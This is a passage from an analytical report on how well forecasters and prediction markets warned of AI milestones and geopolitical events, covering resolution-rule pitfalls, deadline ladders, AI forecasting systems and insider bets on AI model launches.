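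Whether the gold medals were a capability jump is also debatable. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any they had solved. One reader of the OpenAI announcement estimated an 8% chance that the third problem would be as easy as it was.

Before the contest, Greg Burnham gave AlphaProof, a Google system that writes computer-checkable proofs, a 70% chance of gold. Nearly all of that 70% depended on the problem set being favorable. It was, but the systems that succeeded were general language models working in ordinary prose, which Burnham had not expected so soon.

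The problems, which were part of what made gold likely, were public before 19 July. Anyone with the expertise could have read them, seen that five were within reach of AI, and bought the contract. Its price apparently fell or did not move.

Still, 38% is a substantial probability. An official who needed to prepare for an AI gold medal should have been preparing on 9 July, whichever way the price had moved since January. The same applies to the 30% before AlphaGo. Events at those odds happen about one time in three, so anyone who treats them as ruled out is misreading the forecast.

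### Contracts that settled on something else

A real-money market on the same Olympiad did worse because of its resolution rules. Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* drew 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. Its rules tied the result to two outside competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, rather than to whether any AI had reached a gold-level score. The last trades priced Yes at a tenth of a cent, although AIs from two companies had reached that score.

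Some traders had anticipated this. In the spring, one noticed that real-money markets were near 30% while Manifold was near 70%. Another replied that the real-money contracts were probably about an open-source AI.

The same thing happened a year later. In June 2026, Yes traded at 82% on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, which used the same two competitions. A later copy of the page, made after AI systems had scored 100% at that summer's Olympiad, shows 22%. Only about $10,000 had been traded, so a few traders reading the rules could have caused the whole drop. An automatic alarm would have treated the drop as a sign that AI was weaker at mathematics than expected.

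The ARC-AGI contracts had a similar problem because they required more than a high score. Four days before o3's announcement, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49%. Winning the prize required an efficient, open-source solution, and o3 was neither. The page for Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* later listed the contract at 9%. Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* limited how much an entry could spend. o3 passed 85% only by exceeding that limit, and its cheaper run scored 83%. One trader who bought on the news regretted not reading the rules first.

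Even a contract that settles correctly can take months to do so. In February 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, put it above 16%. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would pay out when either of them acknowledged success. It resolved on 9 December, almost five months after OpenAI's announcement.

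### What happens when forecasters start too low

The best evidence unaffected by hindsight comes from a tournament whose organisers fixed the questions in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity, and stopped accepting forecasts on 31 October. Teams spent four months exchanging arguments, with incentives for accuracy and persuasive reasoning (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

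By the time of the first scoring, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
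| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' forecasts a chance of about one in 500. But one broad advance in language models drove all four, so each group's misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. The expert forecasts may also come from few people, since Hadshar counts only five to nine specialists on the tournament's long-range AI questions.

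Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This gives some reason to doubt that the crowd will spot a break in a trend, though many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, where such a rule tends to work well.

A low starting point also delays an alarm. Suppose a hint appears that is five times as likely if the milestone is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the hint multiplies the odds by five:

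| Probability before the hint | Probability after it |
|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters on Olympiad gold) | 10.5% |
| 8.6% (experts on the same question) | 32% |
| 38% (Manifold on 9 July 2025) | 75% |

An alarm set at 50% would go off only in the last case. Raising a forecast from 2.3% to 50% takes evidence that is about 42 times as likely if the milestone is coming as if it is not, and few hints short of an official announcement are that strong. A crowd that starts too low can therefore update correctly on rumours and still not reach 50% until the milestone is announced.

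One remedy is to watch the odds rather than the probability. A 2021 Metaculus question asked whether the odds of human-level AI by 2040, taken from a separate Metaculus forecast, would triple within a month. Astral Codex Ten considered this a clever way to detect a surprise. Tripling the odds raises a probability of 60% to 81.8%, but raises one of 2.3% only to 6.6%, so the hint above would trigger the alarm. If the forecasts were calibrated, up to 35% of questions starting at 2.3% would reach 6.6% at some point, and over 90% of those would resolve No. The rule makes sense only if the analyst believes the forecasts are too low or can tolerate many false alarms.

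The tournament's forecasts froze a month before ChatGPT came out, so they show where people started and not how they would have updated. A series of median predictions for Olympiad gold, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, shows the updating:

| Forecast made in | Median predicted year |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

Every revision moved the predicted date earlier, but the last forecast was still a year too late. The series gave fairly good warning for planning years ahead, most of it by July 2022, but no warning of the month.

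Experts were also too cautious about research mathematics. Two days after the Olympiad announcement, Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." The proof came 16 months later. Litt gave no probability and allowed that the main obstacles might soon be overcome, so his answer was a reasonable reading of the public evidence. Sheryl Hsu, on OpenAI's Olympiad team, was closer, saying it would be no surprise if models were deriving new theorems by the following year.

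A fast discovery also leaves less time for news to leak. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution. Checking it would have delayed publication, but traders would still have had far less chance to hear about it than about a model that spends months in training and testing.

### Milestones forecast too early

The same tournament participants who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in clean technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The participants therefore weren't simply pessimistic about technology, and raising all their forecasts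 to correct for the low AI numbers would create other errors.

People have also overestimated AI progress. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected models to score close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the end of 2025. The best score was about 80%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* considered whether faulty questions had capped the scores, but only 5–10% of the questions seem to be faulty, and 87% had been solved by at least one model. Epoch AI thought the overestimate might be due to chance and advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response.

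The error was small compared with those in the 2022 tournament, and it came from a survey taken just as o3 made people more optimistic. The ARC-AGI prize contract, at 49%, was too early by a wider margin, but mainly because traders expected an efficient public solution and got an expensive private one. Neither forecast surged towards a jump that never came, the kind of false alarm that would matter most to a government. Three remembered surprises and a handful of benchmark questions are too few to show how common such false alarms are.

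### AI systems as forecasters

Much of the delay in the earlier cases occurred because people forecast once and didn't update, or never found the question. AI systems can now forecast almost as well as people, and much faster.

At the end of 2024, the best of 44 bots in a Metaculus contest trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 8.9 points on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reviewed the evidence again in July 2026. On another Metaculus scale, extending the trend put the best systems at about 31 points and the top professionals at 36. The systems were gaining 0.9 points a month, so they would catch up in about six months. The 31 points assume that systems with specialised research tools are nine months ahead, an estimate that was about nine months old.

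Direct contests suggest that human and bot forecasters are hard to tell apart in skill. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Midway through the summer cup, Preseen's bot was around 40th, and only two of the spring's top ten humans were in the top ten again. Each cup has only about 50 questions, so luck affects the rankings a lot.

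The difference in speed between AI systems and human forecasters is much clearer. Astral Codex Ten asked a system from another company, FutureSearch, whether a new charity would halve the rate of respiratory infections by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. FutureSearch's answer took five minutes and cost $8, while commissioning human superforecasters can take weeks.

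When a public report comes out, the median on a busy Metaculus question may take a week to respond, while an AI forecaster that answers in five minutes could reflect it that afternoon. The shorter lag is valuable to a government that would otherwise wait a week, but it adds no lead time.

AI forecasters could give earlier warning by finding public facts that no reporter has noticed. For example, Anthropic's draft announcement of Claude Mythos Preview was in a searchable data store before Fortune found it. Anonymous models on Arena are another example. The 2025 Olympiad problems were also public in the three days before OpenAI's post, and a system good at judging their difficulty might have raised its forecast then. This approach would not have helped with AlphaGo, because DeepMind kept the match secret.

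It is less clear that the systems would forecast AI progress well. According to Astral Codex Ten, they can be trusted on elections and wars, but perhaps not on events unlike any in their track record. A machine that matches superforecasters overall might also repeat their 2.3% forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two well-known sceptics of AI hype, go further and predict that AI will never meaningfully beat trained humans at geopolitical forecasting, because chance limits how accurate either can be.

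A bot can also trade without adding any information. In 2025, one bot trading in Manifold's Olympiad contract commented that the market was at 63%, gave AI's fast learning as its reason to buy, and offered to buy at 65%. If most traders behaved this way, the aggregate forecast would update quickly, but mostly in response to its own price.

Cost limits how often forecasts can be rerun. At $8 a forecast, rerunning 100 milestone questions daily would cost about $290,000 a year, and rerunning them hourly would cost about $7 million. At most three days passed between the Olympiad result and its announcement, so a daily check would have been frequent enough to detect a rise in probability if one had occurred.

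## How early prediction-market prices move before unscheduled events

Too few AI milestones have surviving prices from before the event to show how often a market gives warning. Geopolitics offers many more cases, because Polymarket traders have bet on hundreds of strikes, ceasefires and summits. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) used these bets for the largest direct test so far of market prices as early warnings. They collected all 1.24 billion trades, across 2.37 million markets, that Polymarket's public blockchain recorded between November 2022 and September 2026.

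Some people already treat these prices as warnings. Dow Jones agreed in January 2026 to display Polymarket odds in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*. An article in the US Army's *Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin* proposed using such odds as leading indicators of security threats.

### Why high accuracy says little about warnings

In March 2025, Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before resolution. It counted a market as correct if the price was on the right side of 50%. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) put the figure at 94% four hours before the event.

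Of the Yes/No markets that Polymarket had settled by September 2026, 74% resolved No, so a website that showed 1% for every question would have been 74% accurate without warning of any event. If 26 of every 100 markets resolve Yes, 90.4% accuracy could mean recall as low as 63%, because every error could be a missed event. If only 10 in 100 resolve Yes, recall could be as low as 4%. Alex McCullough, the data scientist behind the figures, similarly explained that long-dated markets look more accurate because many of their outcomes are clearly unlikely.

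Fan and colleagues instead measured recall, counting an event as predicted if its contract stood at 50% or more at a given time before the first public report. This is a lenient test of early warning because it doesn't require a sudden move, so a contract that has stood at 80% for months counts as a success.

The US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 shows the difference between the two measures. A week earlier, Polymarket had 25 contracts on whether the US would strike by various dates. Seven had deadlines before the strike, and all seven were correctly priced below 50%. The other 18 resolved Yes, but only eight of them were priced above 50%. Accuracy was therefore 60%, while recall was 44%.

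### The last week before an event

Fan and colleagues started with 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts. They kept those that resolved Yes and that a single news report could settle, merged markets about the same event, and removed elections, official statements and anything scheduled in advance. An AI agent then searched the web twice for the earliest report of each event, with a third search if the first two disagreed. After dropping events whose dates were still doubtful, they had 208 left. They compared these with 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, whose dates traders know in advance.

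| Time before the first public report | Geopolitical events at 50% or more | Central-bank decisions at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |
| Six hours | 64% | – |
| One minute | 78% | – |

The 43% seven-day recall covers only the 132 events that had a contract trading a week ahead. For the other 76, the main contract opened during the final week. Counting those as missed lowers the recall to 27%. Even 27% is too high an estimate for all conflicts, because the sample excludes events that never had a market.

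Some of the rise in the last six hours may come from dating errors. In 157 of 353 markets, the price reached near-certainty a median of three hours before the report the agent found. Traders may have had private information, or the agent may have missed an earlier report. Among the 126 events whose times the searches agreed on to within six minutes, the share priced at 50% or more rose only from 67% to 75% over those six hours. The figure for one day before the event is more robust, at 61% for the same events.

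Recall also depended heavily on the kind of event. One day ahead, the median price was 97% for talks, meetings and calls, 76% for sanctions and other diplomatic measures, and 32% for military strikes and ceasefires. This is probably because many people prepare for a summit and have little need to hide it, while a strike often depends on surprise. Prices do sometimes give warning of strikes. In June 2025, markets put the chance of US strikes on Iran's nuclear programme that week at 58%, when many Middle East experts dismissed the idea, according to the survey in Asterisk.

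Fan and colleagues found no sign that contracts with more trading gave earlier warning, after allowing for the type of event, the deadline and the age of the contract. The Asterisk survey likewise found no significant link between trading volume and accuracy in markets that lasted less than 90 days.

Prices depended more on the contract's deadline. One day before the event, the median price was 10% for contracts that expired within a day after it and 78% for those with at least 90 days left. Traders often expected the event to happen, but later than it did.

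### Reading several deadlines as one forecast

On 21 February, a week before the strike, the contract for a strike by 28 February traded at 20%, the one for 31 March at 63% and the one for 31 December at 75%. Such a set of contracts is called a deadline ladder. Any strike by February is also a strike by December, so prices should never fall as the deadline gets later. Fan and colleagues smooth prices that break this order, though prices broke it by more than two points on only 0.6% of the days they studied.

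They then split the forecast into two parts:

F(d) = πG(d)

F(d) is the probability that the event happens by date d, π is the probability that it happens by the last deadline, and G(d) is the probability that it happens by d, given that it happens by the last deadline. For Iran, π was 0.75 and F(28 February) was 0.20, so G(28 February) was 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27. Traders thought a strike that year was likely, but that if one came, there was only about a one-in-four chance it would come within the week.

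A ladder also gives probabilities for dates that have no contract. Fan and colleagues assume that, between two deadlines, an event that has not yet happened has the same chance of happening each day. With that assumption, the three prices above are enough to calculate a 33% chance of a strike by 7 March. Someone relying on a single contract to cover 7 March would have had to use the one for 31 March, at 63%, and would have thought the near-term risk almost twice as high.

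Traders misjudged the date in both directions. The contract for a strike by 31 January reached 78% on 14 January but resolved No. The contract for 28 February traded near 60% on 30 January, at 20% on 21 February and at 7% the day before the strike. Nearly all of that fall came from the approaching deadline, because traders barely changed their view of the risk on any given day. A price of 60% with 29 days left implies a chance of about 3% a day. At that rate, the price should be 20% with a week left and between 3% and 6% with a day or two left.

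The public had little warning even in the last hours before the news broke. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes an account that placed its first bet 71 minutes beforehand, when the market still implied a 17% chance of the event.

### How much prices reveal about dates

Fan and colleagues measured how much traders knew about whether and when an event would happen by taking the logarithm of the probability each ladder gave to the outcome that occurred. That probability is π times a timing probability, so its logarithm is the sum of a "whether" part and a "when" part. For the three Iran contracts on 21 February, the total score is log₂ 0.20, or −2.32. The "whether" part is log₂ 0.75, or −0.42, and the "when" part is log₂ 0.27, or about −1.9. A perfect score is zero, so most of the error was about timing.

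The researchers compared each part with a simple forecast that lacked the market's information about that part. The forecast of whether the event would happen was the rate at which events on similar ladders had happened. The timing forecast used the market's own π but gave each day up to the last deadline the same chance. Over 12,573 ladder-days (one ladder on one day), prices added 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, so only about one eighth of the information concerned timing.

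Even so, a price can contain timing information without being high enough to trigger an alarm. The market put a 20% chance on a strike on Iran in the week to 28 February. Spreading the 75% chance of a strike evenly over the rest of the year would have put only 3% on that week.

The one-eighth figure is uncertain. The thousands of ladder-days come from just 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the US and Iran, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. The timing information reduced the error of the simple forecast by 9% (95% interval −7% to 26%). Against a second reference, which allowed for how quickly such events usually happen, the reduction was 18% (8% to 26%). The timing part counts only when the event happens, which was true for a third of the ladder-days. On those days, prices added 0.11 bits of information about timing.

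Nearly all the timing information came from days when π was already at least 50%. When an event still looked unlikely, the market predicted its date less accurately than if the probability had been spread evenly over the remaining days.

A second test used the first deadline priced at 50% or more as the market's predicted date. It took prices from one day before 50 of the events, when 42 ladders had such a date. The predicted date was a median of 18 days after the event and fell within three days of it in only 11 cases. Some of that error comes from the spacing of the deadlines, since a market with only month-end deadlines cannot give the 10th as its predicted date.

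The researchers split profits in the same way. Suppose someone bought 100 Yes contracts on a strike by 28 February at 20 cents each and made $80. By their formula, about $7 of the profit came from the strike happening at all and $73 from it happening so soon. Across all accounts, gains and losses from timing totaled $836 million, compared with $662 million from betting on whether events would happen.

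A few large accounts seemed to have skill in timing. Fan and colleagues estimate that 1.4% to 3.8% of accounts that had bet on timing in at least five ladders had real skill. There may well be insiders in particular cases, but on average, tracking what skilled, new or very large accounts had bought in the past day did not improve predictions of an event within three days once current prices were taken into account.

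### Warnings of an event within a week

Of the 12,573 ladder-days, 494 (3.9%) were followed by the event within seven days. The table compares two predictors of this outcome, F(d) from the whole ladder and the price of the first contract whose deadline is at least seven days away. The counts are approximate because they come from the published percentages.

| Rule for a warning | True warnings | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
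|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single contract at 50% or more | 215 | 677 | 43.5% | 24.1% |
| Whole ladder at 50% or more | 93 | 116 | 18.8% | 44.5% |
| Single contract, threshold set to catch half | 247 | 924 | 50% | 21.1% |
| Whole ladder, threshold set to catch half | 247 | 685 | 50% | 26.5% |

When both methods catch half the events, the ladder gives about 240 fewer false alarms. This is a useful gain for a calculation that needs only the prices on one web page. A machine-learning model trained on other ladders did no better. But almost three in four of the ladder's warnings were false.

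The single contract's price may have been right despite its low precision at 50%, because a contract that expires in a month can correctly be priced at 60% when the chance for the coming week is only 20%. A calibrated forecast should be right at least half the time when it is at 50% or more, and the ladder's precision of 44.5% is much closer to that.

These prices are more useful to readers who need to know whether an event is likely than to those who need to know which week it will happen. A 75% chance of a strike by December was reason enough for a shipping company to plan another route, but it was much less useful to an embassy deciding whether to evacuate on Friday.

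### Which AI events resemble a strike?

Fan and colleagues studied only one platform and no AI events, so applying their results to AI requires some guesswork. A new model's release probably falls somewhere between a rate decision and a summit. The company chooses a date, and staff, testers and business partners learn of it in advance, but there is usually no public calendar.

Some evidence suggests that markets can forecast launch dates when informed people trade. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) describes a study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz of markets inside Google, Ford and a third company, where employees traded on outcomes including sales and product launch times. The prices were well calibrated. Public markets lack most of these informed employees, but bets on one new OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information. After the launch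 of GPT-5.2, Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reported suspicions that some traders had inside knowledge.

Central-bank decisions are easy to forecast partly because their dates are known, and partly because central bankers usually signal what they will do, which gives traders good evidence about the decision. Hints about an AI model's launch date reveal little about what the model can do, so a market could predict every release date correctly without giving any warning of a capability jump.

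Research breakthroughs are more like military strikes, and probably harder to predict. A government chooses when to strike and may have to move ships and aircraft where others can see them. Researchers often don't know when or whether they will succeed. Some discoveries, like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, also happen too fast for much news to leak. If markets gave strikes and ceasefires a median probability of 32% a day ahead, the 56% recall for all geopolitical events is probably too optimistic for breakthroughs.

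The market must also exist before the event. More than a third of the geopolitical events in the study had no main contract a week beforehand, even though conflict is a popular subject for bets. The Asterisk survey counted 199 conflict markets that resolved daily or weekly. Contracts on unexpected AI advances are much harder to write, since someone has to imagine the advance first.

A model already in use inside a company is a more hopeful case because a price has time to move. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was in internal use for 30 days before the leak. But traders would need a contract on what the model can do, rather than on its release date.

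The distinction between whether and when also applies to general AI. Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket at one point implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce general AI in the following year, while traders on Manifold thought it was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036, The Information reported. These contracts cover different events, so they can't be read as a series of deadlines for the same milestone. Still, someone who saw only the Kalshi and Polymarket prices could easily mistake "probably not next year" for "probably not for decades". Contracts with several deadlines for one well-defined milestone would be much more informative.

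AI contracts may show more early price movement than a typical market because most contracts on AI releases concern a single company. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that trades in contracts about a single company or person moved prices more than trades in contracts about the wider economy. The moves were almost entirely permanent, which suggests that the trades reflected private information.

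The same contracts also had a bias that would cause false alarms. Buyers paid too much for Yes at every price level, so an event priced at 50% happened less than half the time.

### Lead and lag for technology contracts

There is very little direct evidence on technology. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes a score for the share of a price's total move that happens before the news is public. If a contract opens at 20%, stands at 60% just before the first report and resolves Yes, it has made 40 of its 80 points of movement early, for a score of 0.5. A score of zero means the price made no net move before the news, and a negative score means it moved away from the outcome.

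In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) tried to apply the score to 12,708 Polymarket markets in which insiders could have an advantage. Only 88 could be scored, mostly because the others had unclear resolution criteria, lacked a reliable event date or resolved No at a deadline. Contracts on product launches and AI-model rankings were in a group that also included military events. For the period after the 2024 US election, that group had 19 contracts, only about six of them on companies.

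The group's median score was −0.55. At that score, a contract that opened at 40% would have fallen to 7% just before the event, much like the Iran contract. Correcting for the approach of the deadline raised the median to −0.34. These scores do not suggest that prices typically rise before the news, but six company contracts are not enough to draw a conclusion about AI. Also, only 12 of the 88 scores held steady when Nechepurenko slightly changed the assumed time of the event.

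Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, had a much larger sample but asked instead whether journalists quote a market's odds more often after a large price move. They found 44,976 moves of at least five points in 2024 and 2025 that came with heavy one-sided trading. Journalists quoted the market's odds about 33% more often over the three days after these moves. The study cannot show that traders were ahead of reporters, because it compared days rather than hours and the same news could have both moved the price and prompted the articles.

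The platform averages about 62 of these moves a day, which is a problem for anyone designing an alarm. Even an analyst who followed up only the five-point moves with strong buying or selling behind them would have little time for other work.

Results are more encouraging for company earnings, which come out on known dates. *Financial Prediction Markets* examines contracts that pay if a company's earnings beat the average analyst forecast. It reports that expectations taken from the contract prices were more accurate than the analysts' forecasts and changed before them. This fits the central-bank results, but the contracts concern earnings for a quarter that has already ended.

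In at least one AI case, a market price moved before the news broke. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes a play-money market that anticipated a public letter on the risk of human extinction from AI. One reader objected that this was not a prediction, because people who already knew about the letter had created the market and driven its price.

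## Insider bets on AI releases and rankings

An employee who knows when an AI company will launch its next model can bet on the date, and can do so anonymously on Polymarket's international platform. Since 2025, several accounts have made well-timed bets on AI launches. Their trades are the most direct evidence that public market prices can reflect private information about AI.

Much of this trading is on launch dates. A release contract pays out if a company launches a product by a given day, for example if OpenAI releases a new model by 13 December. Traders can also bet on which company's model will rank first on Arena's leaderboard at the end of the month.

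An insider betting on a release needs to know only the launch schedule. A bet on the leaderboard also requires some idea of how much Arena's voters will like the model. Developers who enter models anonymously can find this out early, and Arena's own staff can see the votes. The price of a ranking contract can therefore reflect a model's quality, but only partly, because the contract pays the same whether the model wins by two points or a hundred.

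A ranking contract is also a poor guide to progress at the leading company. OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026* described Polymarket traders as overwhelmingly backing Anthropic. If the favourite's contract trades at 90 cents, news that the company has an extraordinary model can raise the price by at most 10 cents. The same news about a rival whose contract trades at 5 cents could multiply that contract's price.

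### Bets placed just before a launch

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) points out that a Polymarket contract on the week of GPT-5's release began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch. Insiders may have been buying, or traders may have noticed public hints, but either way the new information was about the release date. According to Björkegren, information about how much better the model would be had been coming out gradually for months. GPT-5 turned out to be on the ECI's existing trend, so anyone who took the rise as a warning of a capability jump would have raised a false alarm.

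The bets on OpenAI's web browser, launched in October 2025, look more suspicious. Unusual Whales, a company that tracks unusual trades, found that 13 wallets (blockchain accounts) with no previous activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. All 13 were opened in the 40 hours before the announcement. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as likely based on inside knowledge from OpenAI, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. One person can open many wallets, so far fewer than 60 people may be involved.

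Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* describes a $40,000 bet, placed from a new wallet, that the browser would launch by the end of October. The bet made $7,000. The $47,000 payout implies an average price of about 85 cents, so other traders already thought the launch was likely and the price had little room left to rise.

In November, an account called AlphaRaccoon made more than $150,000 by picking the exact launch day of Google's Gemini 3. Gizmodo noted that the odds on this bet were much less lopsided than on some of the account's later ones. In the week before 11 December, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported. That figure comes from the trades displayed on the accounts, which show when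 people bet and how much, but not whether they had inside information or guessed well.

OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 for trading on prediction markets, according to The Information. The dismissal is stronger evidence of insider trading than a well-timed bet, because an employer can check what an employee had access to. It does not show that the employee owned any of the wallets Unusual Whales flagged.

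These bets gave hours or days of notice and mostly concerned dates. Knowing a launch date has some value to a government, which could have its testers ready that morning. But the price of a release contract can fall just as capability jumps. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, so an insider betting on whether it would reach the public by summer should have bought No, which would have lowered the price.

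### The charges against a Google engineer

US prosecutors have since charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, over other bets by AlphaRaccoon. According to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), this was the first such case against an employee of a public company. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Spagnuolo ran the account, risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. Prosecutors say the trades came shortly after he opened internal data in a tool marked "Google Confidential". He faces one count each of violating the Commodity Exchange Act, wire fraud and money laundering.

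The alleged insider bets were at least 23 contracts Spagnuolo bought on who would be in the year's top trending Google searches, according to Carlton Fields' *DOJ and CFTC Run New Routes to Pursue Insider Trading Case*. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention the Gemini 3 bet, so the claim that it relied on inside information remains a suspicion.

The case still shows that a market price can miss information that many insiders could look up. Prosecutors told the court that traders gave the singer D4vd almost no chance of being the most-searched person when AlphaRaccoon bet on him. Allyn (2026) reports in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* that Google said the engineer had used a tool open to all its employees. The price of a contract on an AI model could likewise stay low if everyone with inside knowledge obeys company policy and doesn't trade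 on it.

None of these allegations is a finding of guilt. In July, the engineer's lawyers told the judge that they were considering several defences, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*. One possible defence is that US law does not apply to the trades. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* explains that Polymarket bars US customers from its international platform, so the contracts may have had only a weak connection to US commerce. The government may answer that Polymarket has a US location.

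### Why flagged traders look better than they are

Analysts looking for insiders usually search for new wallets that make large bets on unlikely outcomes, stick to one subject and nearly always win. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, applied a version of this search to every Polymarket market settled by 5 May 2026. It defined a long-shot bet as at least $2,500 staked within an hour on an outcome priced at 35% or less (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*).

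*Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 of these bets and classified 12,355 wallets. It labelled 556 of the wallets "orcas", its word for potential insiders. Orcas often opened an account, quickly won long-shot bets in a niche market, cashed out and disappeared. The 152 that did best in military markets made $8 million and won 97.2% of their bets on average.

That win rate doesn't measure the method's precision, because the group chose the wallets partly because they had won. Suppose 10,000 uninformed traders and 30 insiders each make three separate bets at 30 cents, and the insiders always win. Of the uninformed traders, 270 (2.7%) will win all three by luck. An analyst who later searches for perfect records will find 300 wallets, only 30 of which belong to insiders. The table shows the results if the analyst then copies each wallet's next bet, again at 30 cents.

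| Owners of the flagged wallets | Wallets | Past win rate | Wins on the next bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky traders | 270 | 100% | 81 |
| Insiders | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| All | 300 | 100% | 111 (37%) |

A 37% success rate is higher than the 30% implied by the price, so the flags are somewhat informative. But it is far below the perfect record that drew the analyst's attention. The collective says luck may explain some of its orcas.

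Insider Finder, a commercial tool that flagged the $40,000 browser bet, has a similar problem. About 85% of the flagged trades that its creator posted on X won. Readers can learn very little from that rate without the prices, because bets at 85 cents, like the one on the browser, should win 85% of the time even without inside information. The creator also chose which trades to post. A proper test would set the flagging rule in advance, record the price at the moment of each flag and count every flagged trade. Fan and colleagues found that following new or very large accounts did not improve on current prices in geopolitical markets.

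Flagging also misses people. In April 2026, prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier, with using classified information to win about $410,000 on bets linked to Venezuela. Chepkova reports that he had built up his position slowly and was not among the 152 military orcas. An AI researcher who bought a few contracts each week from an old account would be just as hard to spot.

Copying can still make prices respond faster. Hours before the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, one orca bet on military action, and a bot and a large trader followed with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. Discord users pointed each other to AlphaRaccoon's account before Google published its search list. But copiers usually know only that someone has made an unusual bet, so they will also amplify a lucky newcomer's bets.

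### The rules in late 2026

Insider trading law fits these markets awkwardly. Under the classical theory, a company insider who trades its shares on secret information breaks a duty to its shareholders. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (Mealey's Emerging Securities Litigation, 2026) explains that a bet on a launch date usually involves no shareholders. Prosecutors can instead use the misappropriation theory, under which the trader wrongs whoever entrusted them with the information (in the Google case, the employer).

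On this theory, how a trader learned something matters more than how few people know it. An engineer who bets on a confidential launch date betrays the company, but a stranger who recognises an unreleased model among Arena's anonymous entries generally owes the company nothing and can bet on that knowledge. Outsiders who are good at finding public clues can therefore keep betting even when the rules are enforced.

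In February 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these contracts, said in an advisory that it has the authority to prosecute insider trading and other fraud on event-contract platforms (Littman, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory*). On 23 November, the agency approved new data-reporting requirements for contracts in which traders put up the full amount they could lose (Crowdfund Insider, 2026, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*). Reporting under the new rule starts on 29 January 2027, and exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

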